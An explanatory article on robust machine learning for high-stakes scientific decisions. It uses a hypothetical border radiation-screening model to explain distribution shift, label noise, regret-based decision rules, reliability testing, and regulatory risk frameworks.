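# Robust machine learning for high-regret scientific decisions: shifted data, wrong labels, unknown transformations and deliberate corruption

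## What a high-regret decision is and how data go wrong

Robust machine learning tries to build models that still perform well when new data differ from the data used to train them. It matters most where a wrong answer does lasting damage. A bad film recommendation briefly gives a customer a slightly worse time, but misclassifying a radioactive material can get people hurt. Bhavya Kailkhura, who works on safe AI at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US national-security laboratory, made this comparison in a 2021 LLNL article.

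Livermore calls work of the second sort "high regret", which its page on machine-learning safety explains as work where "faulty decisions can risk human safety or incur significant costs." In the slides *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, Kailkhura counts wasted experimental resources and lost opportunities among those costs. The 2021 article uses the phrase a little differently, for situations where small or complex data sets make a model more likely to go wrong. The severity of an error is a better guide than its likelihood, since a very rare error can still be intolerable. A high-regret decision is therefore one in which a wrong choice can harm people or cause large, hard-to-reverse losses. (Decision theorists use "regret" more narrowly, for the gap between what a choice yielded and what the best available choice would have yielded.) A task is mission-critical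 if its failure stops an organisation from doing what it exists to do. Livermore describes many, though not necessarily all, of its mission-critical applications as high regret.

The 2021 article lists materials science, threat detection, healthcare and inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse. A Livermore poster by Anirudh, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Advancing Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, adds the power grid.

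Machine learning has since spread well beyond one laboratory. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The programme's first-year portfolio contained 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The October 2026 awards gave $159 million to 12 projects, whose work includes a simulated twin of the fusion device SPARC and a shared platform for running particle accelerators autonomously. A year after the launch, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry. Congress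 had not settled the 2027 budget, and the mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that making existing data sets fit for AI would still take a huge amount of effort. These figures measure funding and ambition, not how many consequential decisions already depend on a model.

### Training, testing and the assumption of like data

At an imaginary border crossing, every vehicle rolls slowly between two pillars that hold radiation detectors. The detectors count the gamma rays in each of 1,000 energy channels, and these 1,000 counts are the vehicle's spectrum. Radioactive substances emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so their spectra have peaks in known places. Caesium-137, which is used in industrial gauges, has a peak near 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and potassium-40, which occurs naturally in fertiliser, has one near 1,461 keV. A model must use each spectrum to decide whether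 to let the vehicle through or send it aside for closer inspection.

Nobody writes the rules for this by hand. In supervised learning, developers gather examples with known answers, here a library of spectra, each with a label that names the source. The model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. A training program runs spectra through the formula, compares the outputs with the labels, scores the disagreement with a "loss function", and shifts the adjustable numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it does so again, many thousands of times. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, writes the quantity that training drives down as

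R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(x_m), y_m) ]

where h is the model, x₁ to x_m are the spectra, y₁ to y_m their labels, m the number of examples and L the loss. It is simply the average loss over the library. The operators of the crossing care about something else, the expected loss over the vehicles still to come:

R(h) = E[ L(h(X), Y) ]

where X and Y stand for the spectrum and true source of a vehicle drawn at random from future traffic. Statistical theory ties the two together. If the library is a random sample of that same traffic, the first quantity approaches the second as the library grows, provided the model is not too flexible for the amount of data.

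A very flexible model can largely memorise its library, so developers keep some labelled spectra out of training and score the finished model on this test set. The score is a fair estimate of future performance only if future cases come from the same population as the test cases. Similarly, even a flawless poll of one town is a poor guide to the next, and polling more people in the first town does not help.

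That condition often fails. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes traditional machine learning as resting on a single unchanging distribution, and change as inevitable in real applications. In one of its examples, a racing drone's controller, trained by trial and error, beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions beat it easily once the organisers changed the track slightly.

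Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, trained networks to identify radioactive sources from simulated gamma spectra, because real spectra are slow and expensive to collect and label. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, they report that one of these networks had an accuracy of 0.754 on spectra from a real detector. Further training, using unlabelled spectra from the real setting, pushed the network to represent simulated and real spectra alike and raised its accuracy to 0.904. The error rate fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, which is a large improvement but still high for border screening. The further training also required someone to have collected data from the new setting.

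### What separates these decisions from consumer uses

Varshney sorted applications of machine learning into two groups. In one, predictions support decisions that profoundly affect people's lives, such as diagnosis, lending and prison sentences. In the other, each prediction matters little but there are very many of them, as in choosing how far to compress a video stream or which news story to put on top. He found that the consequential applications usually have the poorest data, though he saw no reason in principle why they should. A web portal can train on billions of examples and test changes on live users, whereas a hospital has fewer cases, is less sure that they resemble its next patients, and sometimes will only ever use the model on a handful of patients. With so few uses, the model's actual error can differ greatly from its average error, so a low average gives little reassurance.

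Averages mislead in another way when the important cases are rare. *Threat determination for radiation detection from the Remote Sensing Laboratory* (Ford, Hague and colleagues, 2019) describes the task of finding a few encounters with dangerous sources among many more with harmless medical and industrial ones. Suppose that a million vehicles pass the invented crossing and five carry something dangerous. A model that lets every vehicle through is right 99.9995% of the time but misses all five.

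Systems used for high-regret decisions may also get little feedback on their errors. A web portal's engineers learn within seconds whether a reader clicked, but an airport luggage scanner, in an example from LLNL, evaluates one bag after another without feedback on whether it was right. At the crossing, the feedback is one-sided. Inspectors open the vehicles that the model flags, so they discover false alarms, but a missed source passes through unrecorded. A month with fewer alarms may therefore mean that the model has improved or that it is missing more sources.

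The operators also cannot undo a mistake, whereas a viewer can switch off a bad film. A fusion experiment destroys its target even if the model chose bad settings, and a dangerous source that has left the crossing could be anywhere in the country. Finally, some of the people who pass a radiation detector want it to miss what they are carrying.

The contrast is too simple as a division between science and consumer products, though. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the National Academies, its perception system kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Lending and sentencing are also high-regret decisions outside laboratory science. Adversaries operate outside national security too, and Kailkhura's own slides list spam filtering among the targets of attack. Many scientific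 errors, meanwhile, do little harm. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory use Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates variants of existing code, to speed up scientific software. According to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, the generated code must go through rigorous testing and expert review before anyone builds it into an application. A bad variant that fails its test wastes some computer time.

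A single radiation monitor can raise a false alarm or miss smuggled radioactive material, and the miss is far worse. *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*, by Geelhood, Ely and colleagues, describes how US crossings screen all vehicles in a primary check and send only the questionable ones to a secondary check. A false alarm therefore delays a vehicle and takes up an inspector's time. These delays matter because the country has more than 1,400 monitors and nuisance alarms hold up trade, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Redesigning radiation monitors at U.S. ports* notes. High regret is thus a property of a particular decision, and often of only one type of error in it, so calling a whole field high-regret tells readers little. How reliable the model has to be depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

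### Four kinds of corruption

Livermore's page lists the effects of real-world variation on scientific data: bias, noise, unknown transformations, adversarial corruptions and other changes in distribution. It helps to distinguish four kinds of problem at the invented crossing.

Suppose a new motorway opens and lorries from a ceramics district start to use the crossing. Clay tiles are faintly and harmlessly radioactive, and the library contains hardly any tile spectra. The detector works and every label in the library is correct, but the old test score was measured on different traffic. This change in the data is called distribution shift. A tile spectrum unlike anything in the library is out-of-distribution, meaning that the training data do not represent it. Lalor and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift that matter here. In a "prior shift", the proportions of the sources change but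 each source produces the same spectra as before, so P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. This would happen if the library already had good tile spectra and tile lorries became ten times as common. In a "covariate shift", the mix of spectra changes, perhaps because more cargo sits behind thick steel, but the right answer for any given spectrum stays the same, so P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not.

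The library itself can also contain wrong labels, known as label noise. For example, a technician might file forty spectra of a caesium gauge under the name of a hospital isotope. Training on these spectra makes the model more likely to clear caesium as an isotope in a medical patient. If some of them are also in the test set, the scoring program marks the model right when it repeats the technician's mistake and wrong when it identifies the caesium, so the model's score can still be excellent.

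The third problem comes from the instrument. A detector's electronics convert the energy of each gamma ray into a channel number, and the conversion factor, called the gain, drifts with temperature and age. If the gain drops by 3%, the caesium peak moves from 662 to about 642 keV on the recorded scale, and the potassium peak from 1,461 to about 1,417. The model's input has changed, although the cargo and the model have not. A change in how a case is recorded is an unknown transformation if the developers did not specify it in advance. If they had anticipated the drift, they could have added drifted spectra to the library.

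Strictly speaking, a drifting detector also causes a distribution shift. Lalor and colleagues classify gain drift, along with changes in background and geometry, as "concept shift", in which the same source yields different spectra and so P(x | y) changes. They consider it the hardest kind of shift for their methods to correct, because aligning data without labels generally works only when this change is small. Naming detector drift separately is still useful because a technician may be able to correct it with a calibration source, without retraining the model.

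Finally, the smuggler arranges shielding and surrounding cargo so that the spectrum resembles that of something harmless. The altered spectrum is an adversarial input, one that somebody has changed on purpose to make a trained model give a wrong output. A smuggler with a friend inside the agency might instead have false entries added to the library, which is data poisoning. These entries may look exactly like the tired technician's mistakes.

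Problems in the other categories can therefore be deliberate or accidental. Kailkhura, in *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, traces shifts either to intentionally crafted disturbances or to benign natural corruption. The physical change can be identical in both cases, since a load of steel plate weakens a peak whether or not the driver chose it for that reason. But intent affects how often the model receives inputs it gets wrong. Suppose the model wrongly clears one in 1,000 of the dangerous loads that would reach the crossing by chance. A large enough test on representative vehicles would measure that 0.1% failure rate. A smuggler who discovers which loads get through will send only those, and the failure rate on his loads will be close to 100%.

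Kailkhura makes no such distinction in his slides, where he warns that a held-out test set gives no security guarantee because an "attacker/nature" can send inputs unlike it. This is a fair criticism of test sets, but chance and intent require different defences. Sampling can estimate the harm from chance changes, such as those caused by weather, wear and trade. People can seek out a model's mistakes, so defending against them requires a deliberate search for failures or, as in some of Livermore's work, a mathematical proof that none exist within stated limits. In LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, Kailkhura also warns of users who misunderstand how a system works or where it is likely to fail, which can cause trouble without drift or malice. At the crossing, an inspector might take "let through" to mean "contains nothing dangerous",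 when it means only that the spectrum resembles spectra someone labelled harmless.

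## Turning the cost of mistakes into a required reliability

Suppose the agency that runs the imaginary crossing puts the harm from a missed source at 10,000 units and the harm from a needless inspection at 10. The units can be dollars or anything else that lets staff weigh a delayed lorry against an injured crowd. Letting a harmless vehicle through or stopping a dangerous one counts as zero harm.

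Regret is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the action that would have been best in hindsight. Clearing a dangerous vehicle has a regret of 10,000, and opening a load of tiles has a regret of 10. Regret equals loss here only because the best action always has zero loss. If a leaking source did 2,000 units of harm even when inspectors stopped it, the loss from clearing it would still be 10,000, but the regret would be 8,000, because inspectors could not have prevented the other 2,000.

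### Three meanings of regret

Livermore's "high regret" uses the word informally, and nobody has to subtract anything.

Decision theorists calculate regret by subtraction and use it to choose between actions when they cannot put probabilities on what might happen. The minimax regret rule selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) adapts this rule to train models on data from several groups, such as patients at different hospitals.

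In online learning, a program makes one choice after another and sees what each one cost. Regret there is a running total:

Regret_T = [ ℓ₁(a₁) + … + ℓ_T(a_T) ] − min over a of [ ℓ₁(a) + … + ℓ_T(a) ]

where a₁ to a_T are the choices made in T rounds and ℓ₁ to ℓ_T give the loss in each round. The part after the minus sign is the total loss of the best single choice, kept up from start to finish. A "no-regret" learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. The name is flattering, since such a program could clear a dangerous source in its first week. A loss of 10,000 spread over ever more rounds eventually becomes negligible. The program also has to see its losses, and nobody at the crossing hears about the sources that got through.

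### Why guarding against the worst case can be too cautious

A common way to make a model robust is to list the conditions it might meet and train it to minimize its loss in the worst of them. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show how this can go wrong. In their example, a quantity is always 0.1 under steady conditions and is either 0 or 1, with equal chance, under noisy conditions. A model can predict either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

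| Prediction | Loss, steady | Loss, noisy | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss favours a prediction of 0.6 over 0.3, although 0.6 lowers the loss by only 0.03 under noisy conditions and raises it by 0.21 under steady ones. The noisy conditions determine the choice even though 0.25 of their loss is due to chance and no prediction could remove it. Regret is measured against the better of the two predictions under the same conditions, so the unavoidable loss cancels out, and minimising the worst regret favours 0.3. Mo and colleagues, who applied their method to data from hundreds of kidney-transplant centres, make the same point about groups of people. They note that one inherently unpredictable group can dominate training, regardless of the effect on the other groups.

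Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, measure how much profit a newspaper seller can lose through such caution. The seller pays 0.1 for each paper, charges 2, and must order before knowing the demand, which averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Planning from a sample of 1,000 demands gives an order of 116.64 papers, which is high because an unsold paper costs so little. Planning for the worst demand distribution within a set distance of that sample gives 111.57. Fiechtner and Blanchet compared the two orders across all the normal distributions within that distance. The larger order earned more under most of them, and its advantage there was much larger than its shortfall under the others.

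Minimax regret also has problems. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model loses 0.5 in condition A and 0.9 in condition B, while a rival loses slightly more than 0.5 in A and only 0.4 in B. Most people would choose the rival, but the first model has the lower maximum regret. Regret is measured against the best model in each condition, and a third model loses nothing in A, though it is hopeless in B. The first model's largest regret is therefore 0.5, and the rival's is slightly more. Because people suffer the loss rather than the regret, an agency with a firm limit on acceptable harm should also check the worst loss.

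Training for minimax regret does not always add protection either. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that, for squared-error losses and one common measure of distance between distributions, it gives exactly the same model as ordinary training, however large the uncertainty. Agarwal and Zhang guarantee that, with n training examples, their model's worst regret exceeds the best achievable by at most a term proportional to B/√n, where B is the largest factor by which any kind of case can become more common. But if the library holds no tile spectra, no finite B exists for the new tile traffic, and the guarantee gives no bound.

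If the agency at the crossing applies either rule to each vehicle without any probabilities, it gets the same useless advice, which is to open every vehicle. Clearing a vehicle could lead to a loss, and a regret, of 10,000, while inspecting it could lead to at most 10. If 10 vehicles in 100,000 carry a source, 99,990 of the inspections are needless, for a total loss of 999,900 units. Clearing every vehicle would miss all ten sources, for a loss of 100,000. To do better than either policy, the agency needs to know how likely each vehicle is to be dangerous.

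### The probability that justifies an inspection

Call that probability p. Clearing the vehicle costs C_miss if it is dangerous, so the expected loss is p × C_miss. Inspecting it costs C_false if it is harmless, for an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_false. Inspection is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss) = 10 / 10,010 ≈ 0.001

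The newspaper seller follows the same rule. An unsold paper costs 0.1 and a missed sale forgoes 1.9, so the seller should stock another paper whenever it has more than a 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 5% chance of selling.

An inspector who opens every vehicle with at least a 0.001 probability of being dangerous will open about a thousand harmless vehicles for every dangerous one among the borderline cases. This ratio follows from the costs of mistakes, though it can make the detector look broken. About 10 in 100,000 vehicles are dangerous, so the average vehicle has a probability of 0.0001, a tenth of the threshold. A spectrum therefore justifies an inspection once a dangerous vehicle is about ten times as likely as a harmless one to produce it.

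The model's probabilities therefore have to be right in a range where most people would read them all as zero. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies. Suppose the model gives 2,000 vehicles a probability of 0.0005 each, but the true probability is 0.002. On average 4 of them carry a source, so clearing them all costs 40,000 units, whereas inspecting them all would have cost 19,960. Averaged over all 100,000 vehicles, this calibration error is 0.00003, which is too small to show in any summary score rounded to three decimal places.

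The make-up of the library can cause a far larger error. Developers may fill half of it with dangerous sources so that the model has enough of them to learn from, but the model's probabilities are then right only if half of all vehicles are dangerous. In that case, an output of 0.9 means the odds of danger are 9 to 1. In real traffic, the same output means odds of about 9 to 10,000, which is just under the threshold, so the vehicle should go through. Anyone who knows the proportion of dangerous cases in both the library and real traffic can correct for this prior shift.

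The threshold depends on cost estimates, which are uncertain. The calculation assumes that inspectors find every source in the vehicles they open and that the thousandth delay costs no more than the first. The second assumption is doubtful once the queue blocks the motorway. The agency also has to judge the harm from a miss, because no data set contains that figure. If it chose 100,000 units instead of 10,000, the threshold would drop to 0.0001, and the average vehicle would be on the borderline for inspection before anyone looked at its spectrum.

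### What a two-point fall in accuracy costs

At first, the model catches 99% of dangerous vehicles (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. After the traffic changes, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 3%. Here are the expected results for 100,000 vehicles, 10 of which carry a source.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed sources | 0.1 | 1 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.0% |
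| Loss from misses | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss from false alarms | 9,999 | 29,997 |
| Total expected loss | 10,999 | 39,997 |

Accuracy falls by two points, while the expected loss more than triples. A manager who tracked only accuracy would probably see no reason to act.

About two-thirds of the extra loss comes from false alarms, which may be surprising when a miss is a thousand times worse. The formula for the table explains it:

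expected loss = 100,000 × miss rate + 999,900 × false-alarm rate

Harmless vehicles outnumber dangerous ones by ten thousand to one, so one percentage point on the false-alarm rate adds about 10,000 units to the loss, while one point on the miss rate adds 1,000. Which error matters more depends heavily on the loss assigned to each miss. At a million units per miss, the same decline would raise the total loss from about 110,000 to about 1,030,000, and nearly all of the increase would come from missed sources.

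The formula can also convert a tolerable loss into a required reliability. If the agency will accept an expected loss of 20,000 units per 100,000 vehicles, a model with a 1% false-alarm rate can miss up to 10% of sources. At a 1.5% false-alarm rate it can miss only 5%, and at 2% the false alarms alone account for almost all of that loss. Some officials will find a 10% miss rate intolerable however few lorries the model delays. They should either assign a larger loss to each miss or set a separate limit on the miss rate, because in an expected loss a large enough reduction in delays can always offset some missed sources.

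### How much testing a claim needs

Once the agency has a required rate, it has to find out whether the model meets it. Suppose the supplier claims that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 sources. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a miss would be 0.999ⁿ. This drops below 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

so about 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence. Statisticians remember this as the rule of three: divide 3 by the failure rate. One miss during the test pushes the requirement up to roughly 4,700 trials. The 95% describes the test, which a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95% chance of being good enough. The test is also hard on good models, since one that fails only once in 10,000 trials, ten times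 better than the claim, would still stumble on this test about a quarter of the time.

Each trial here has to be a vehicle with a source in it. Even a claim of 99% sensitivity needs 299 trials without a miss. If 10 in every 100,000 vehicles carry a source, about three million vehicles would have to pass through the crossing to supply those trials. A claim of 99.9% sensitivity would need about thirty million. Testers therefore have to stage the trials, by driving sources through on purpose or by adding source spectra to recorded backgrounds.

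It is easy to stage 3,000 trials but hard to make them varied and independent enough to support a broad claim. Sending one caesium gauge through 3,000 times on a dry afternoon tests the model on one gauge, one detector and one kind of weather, and the results are far from independent. The claim then holds only for those conditions. If the agency wants the same assurance separately for five types of cargo at two detector temperatures, it needs 30,000 trials. A trial also counts only if its label is right. If the developers study the failures, adjust the model and rerun the same trials, the calculation no longer applies, because the trials have become part of the training.

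### What the National Academies study recommends

In other settings, 1 in 1,000 would be far too many failures. The National Academies committee gives one in a billion (10⁻⁹) as a common baseline error rate for a safety-critical system that includes an algorithm, and contrasts it with a 2019 model's 97.0% accuracy in recognising objects in photographs. By the rule of three, directly testing a claim of one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure. The system's error rate and the model's accuracy are only loosely comparable, since a car can misread a dozen camera frames and still brake in time. But the committee's conclusion that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone doesn't depend on the exact figures.

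Engineers therefore have to build systems that fail less often than their parts. The committee suggests fault detection and extra sensors, such as radar, that still work when the camera fails. Multiplying the components' failure rates greatly underestimates how often they all fail at once, because real components tend to fail together when they share power supplies, training data or conditions such as fog. For six components that each fail 3% of the time, the multiplication gives less than one joint failure in a billion uses, but this assumes that the failures are independent.

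The committee also wants better components. A model should report its uncertainty for each case, and its accuracy should be reliably high when that uncertainty is low. It should detect cases outside its competence, such as an X-ray that shows a disease missing from its training data, and it should stay accurate under a known range of disturbances. Engineers should be able to trace an error back to the training data or to conditions the model was not built for. In a learned component, the training examples replace the written specification engineers use for conventional parts, so the committee asks for tools to state how much data the component needs and in what ways the data must vary. It also calls for measures tied to particular tasks and scenarios, because general performance scores are usually not enough to judge safety, as the detector table illustrates on a small scale.

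In a feature on the study, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), two committee members described how machine-learning researchers and safety engineers differ. Thomas Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers have concentrated on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate, while machine-learning researchers try to make it work everywhere. The crossing could follow the safety engineers by letting the model clear only slow vehicles at a recently calibrated detector and sending the rest to a hand check.

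Much of the study is a list of research still to do, and it reflects what the committee knew at the end of 2024. The committee wants engineers to verify a component's accuracy across all the conditions in which it will operate. That may be impossible to do in full because, as the committee concedes, the methods for spotting unfamiliar cases rest on assumptions nobody can check before deployment. Partly for that reason, the committee asks for independent investigation of accidents and near misses. It does not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems that contain machine learning.

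### How regulators scale the evidence

Few models need to meet a one-in-a-billion standard, so demanding the same proof from all of them would waste time. Drug regulators base the evidence they require on the decision the model supports. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes this approach in detail for companies that use a model's output as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

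The company first defines the question the model will help answer. It then describes the context of use, which covers exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question. Next it rates the risk by considering both model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious the harm would be if the decision is wrong. The remaining four steps are to plan the tests, run them, document the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

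FDA illustrates model risk with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model's risk is high because both its influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks photographs of every vial for the right fill level. The consequence is also high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium. FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model. For a high-risk model, it may want the architecture, the inputs, the loss function, a full account of the data, stricter performance criteria and, if the model's performance could change, plans to maintain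 it.

The FDA took the core ideas from V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers developed for physics-based computer models of medical devices. A learned model has no equations of motion for an engineer to check, but the engineer can still ask how much depends on its output, as with a physics-based model.

The FDA document was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide updated that month, and even a final version would not be binding. The agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports doubts about who now leads its AI work.

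The same ideas now appear in final guidance elsewhere. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug rules across countries, adopted its *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) in January 2026, and FDA has since issued it as final US guidance. The guideline keeps context of use, model influence and the consequences of a wrong decision, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts M15 guideline*. In *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads the guideline as expressly covering machine learning. For medical devices that use generative AI, FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, which rates risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

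These frameworks give ratings such as "high" and "medium", and leave the company and the regulator to agree on the actual failure rate. The drug guidance also doesn't cover cybersecurity, which a border agency could not ignore. The ratings could also give too much credit to random checks. The agency's model would be rated high risk, because a missed source has a high consequence and a model that decides alone has high influence. By analogy with Drug B, the rating could fall to medium if inspectors independently opened one in every 100 cleared vehicles at random. This check would soon expose a model that was clearing hundreds of sources, just as a sample of vials exposes a badly set filling machine. But if the model missed one source in a month, the inspectors would have only a 1% chance of finding it.

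## Finding and handling wrong labels

When inspectors at the crossing open a vehicle and find nothing, they record it as harmless, and its spectrum may enter the library under that label. If they missed a source inside the chassis, the library holds a dangerous vehicle's spectrum labeled harmless, although nobody made a clerical mistake. The label records what the inspectors found, which is only a proxy for what the vehicle contained.

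Scientific labels go wrong in other ways too. Experts can disagree about the same evidence, such as where a heartbeat's electrical signal begins and ends or how to grade a prostate tumour (Chen, Chern and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*). An assay, a laboratory test of something like a drug's potency, can give different values in laboratories that use different reagents or temperatures. A simulation can run correctly but give the wrong properties for a crystal because the crystal's file lacks some of its atoms. Someone typing results into a database can enter the wrong units. People also falsify labels on purpose, which calls for the defences against tampering.

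### How wrong labels change a test score

Label noise is symmetric if every label has the same chance of being wrong. It is class-dependent if the chance depends on the true answer, as when inspectors overlook 10% of sources but never report one that isn't there. It is case-dependent if the chance also varies with the details of the case, for example because sources are harder to find in a full lorry than in an empty car.

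Symmetric noise has a simple effect on a test with two possible answers. Suppose a model's true error rate is e and the labels are wrong at rate r, independently of the model's mistakes. The scoring program counts an error if the model is wrong and the label right, or if the model is right and the label wrong. If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two answers, and the program counts a success. On average, therefore,

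measured error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = (1 − 2r)e + r

With 5% of labels wrong, a model with a true error of 1% has a measured error of 5.9%, and a model with a true error of 2% has one of 6.8%. Measured error rises with true error as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so symmetric noise doesn't change the expected ranking of models, but it does make the ranking harder to establish. Telling these two models apart on separate test sets would take about five times as many cases as with perfect labels.

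Someone who knows r can recover the true error by subtracting r from the measured error and dividing by 1 − 2r, but the result is sensitive to r. A measured error of 5.9% means a true error of 1% if r is 5%, and 2.1% if r is 4%.

Class-dependent label noise can reverse the ranking. Suppose a test set contains 500 dangerous and 500 harmless spectra, and technicians have mislabeled 30% of the dangerous ones as harmless.

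| | Missed sources | False alarms | True errors | Expected recorded errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 50 | 60 | 204 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 | 80 | 194 |

Model B gets the better score although it makes more mistakes and misses six times as many sources. The wrong labels make some misses look correct and some correct alarms look false. Each extra miss therefore adds only 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 to the recorded total on average, while each false alarm still adds 1.

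Case-dependent noise can hide errors completely if inspectors and the model both miss heavily shielded sources, which is likely when the model learned from those inspectors' labels.

### Rare events and claims of very high accuracy

When a class is rare, a small error rate among the other cases can make many of its labels wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are truly positive, and the labellers mark all 100 correctly but also mark 1% of the 9,900 negatives as positive. That adds 99 false positives, so about half of the 199 recorded positives are wrong, and a perfect model would seem to miss about half of the positives. In the crossing's ordinary traffic, where sources are much rarer, the same 1% error rate would produce about a hundred false positives for every real one.

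Wrong labels also limit the accuracy that a test can demonstrate. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 99%. A model that scores 99.9% must match at least nine-tenths of the wrong labels, so its true accuracy on the test is at most 99.1%.

Correcting the score for noise isn't enough to support the claim, because the tester would have to know the noise rate to well within a tenth of a percentage point. If the tester rechecks 1,000 labels and finds ten wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the noise rate is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. In a test of 3,000 trials with 1% of the labels wrong, a perfect model would appear to fail about 30 times. Staged trials are useful partly because the person who puts the source in the vehicle knows the correct label.

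### What audits have found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged suspicious labels, and crowdworkers checked them. The paper estimated that, on average across the ten sets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. In most of these sets, the labels describe things an ordinary person can recognise, such as the object in a photograph. Scientific labels are usually harder to check.

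*Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources* (Landrum and Riniker, 2024) examines the noise that comes from merging assays in ChEMBL, a public database of published drug measurements. The most common measurement in ChEMBL is the IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves a biological response. Only 54 of its more than 85,000 IC50 assays have data for over 500 compounds, so researchers who want a large training set often merge assays of the same protein. Landrum and Riniker looked for compounds that had been measured in two assays of the same protein.

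They treated differences of up to about a factor of two as ordinary experimental error. With minimal checks, 64% of the paired values differed by more than that, and 27% differed by more than a factor of ten. These figures exclude pairs with identical values, which were probably copied from one paper to another, and pairs exactly 1,000-fold apart, where one value was probably copied with the wrong unit.

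Landrum and Riniker then required the two assays to match in nearly everything ChEMBL records about them, such as the organism, the cell type and the kind of assay. The share of pairs more than tenfold apart fell to 13%, but 48% still differed by more than a factor of two, and the stricter rules discarded almost 99% of the data. Classifying compounds as active or inactive didn't remove the disagreement. At a cut-off of one micromolar, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, was 0.56 with minimal checks and 0.87 with strict ones.

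Chemists expect another measure, Ki, to be more comparable between laboratories because it describes the binding itself. Yet after strict matching, 32% of the Ki pairs still differed by more than tenfold. Much of the disagreement came from 32 assays of one human enzyme by groups with the same corresponding author, and Landrum and Riniker could confirm the problem only by checking the original papers. Removing those assays and others that overlapped with them reduced the figure to 25%.

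A disagreement between assays doesn't show which value is wrong, and both may be right for the conditions each laboratory used. In that case, the error arises when someone merges them under the single label "potency against this protein".

Researchers have found comparable problems in databases of metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Chemists screen MOFs by simulation for uses such as capturing carbon dioxide. *Alarming structural error rates in MOF databases used in data driven workflows* (White et al., 2024) introduced MOSAEC, a program that calculates each metal atom's oxidation state, roughly the charge it carries in the compound, and flags chemically impossible values. One database entry omitted the hydrogen atoms, which X-rays detect poorly, from two water molecules. The yttrium atom beside these molecules therefore appeared to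 have an oxidation state of +7, whereas the original publication gives +3.

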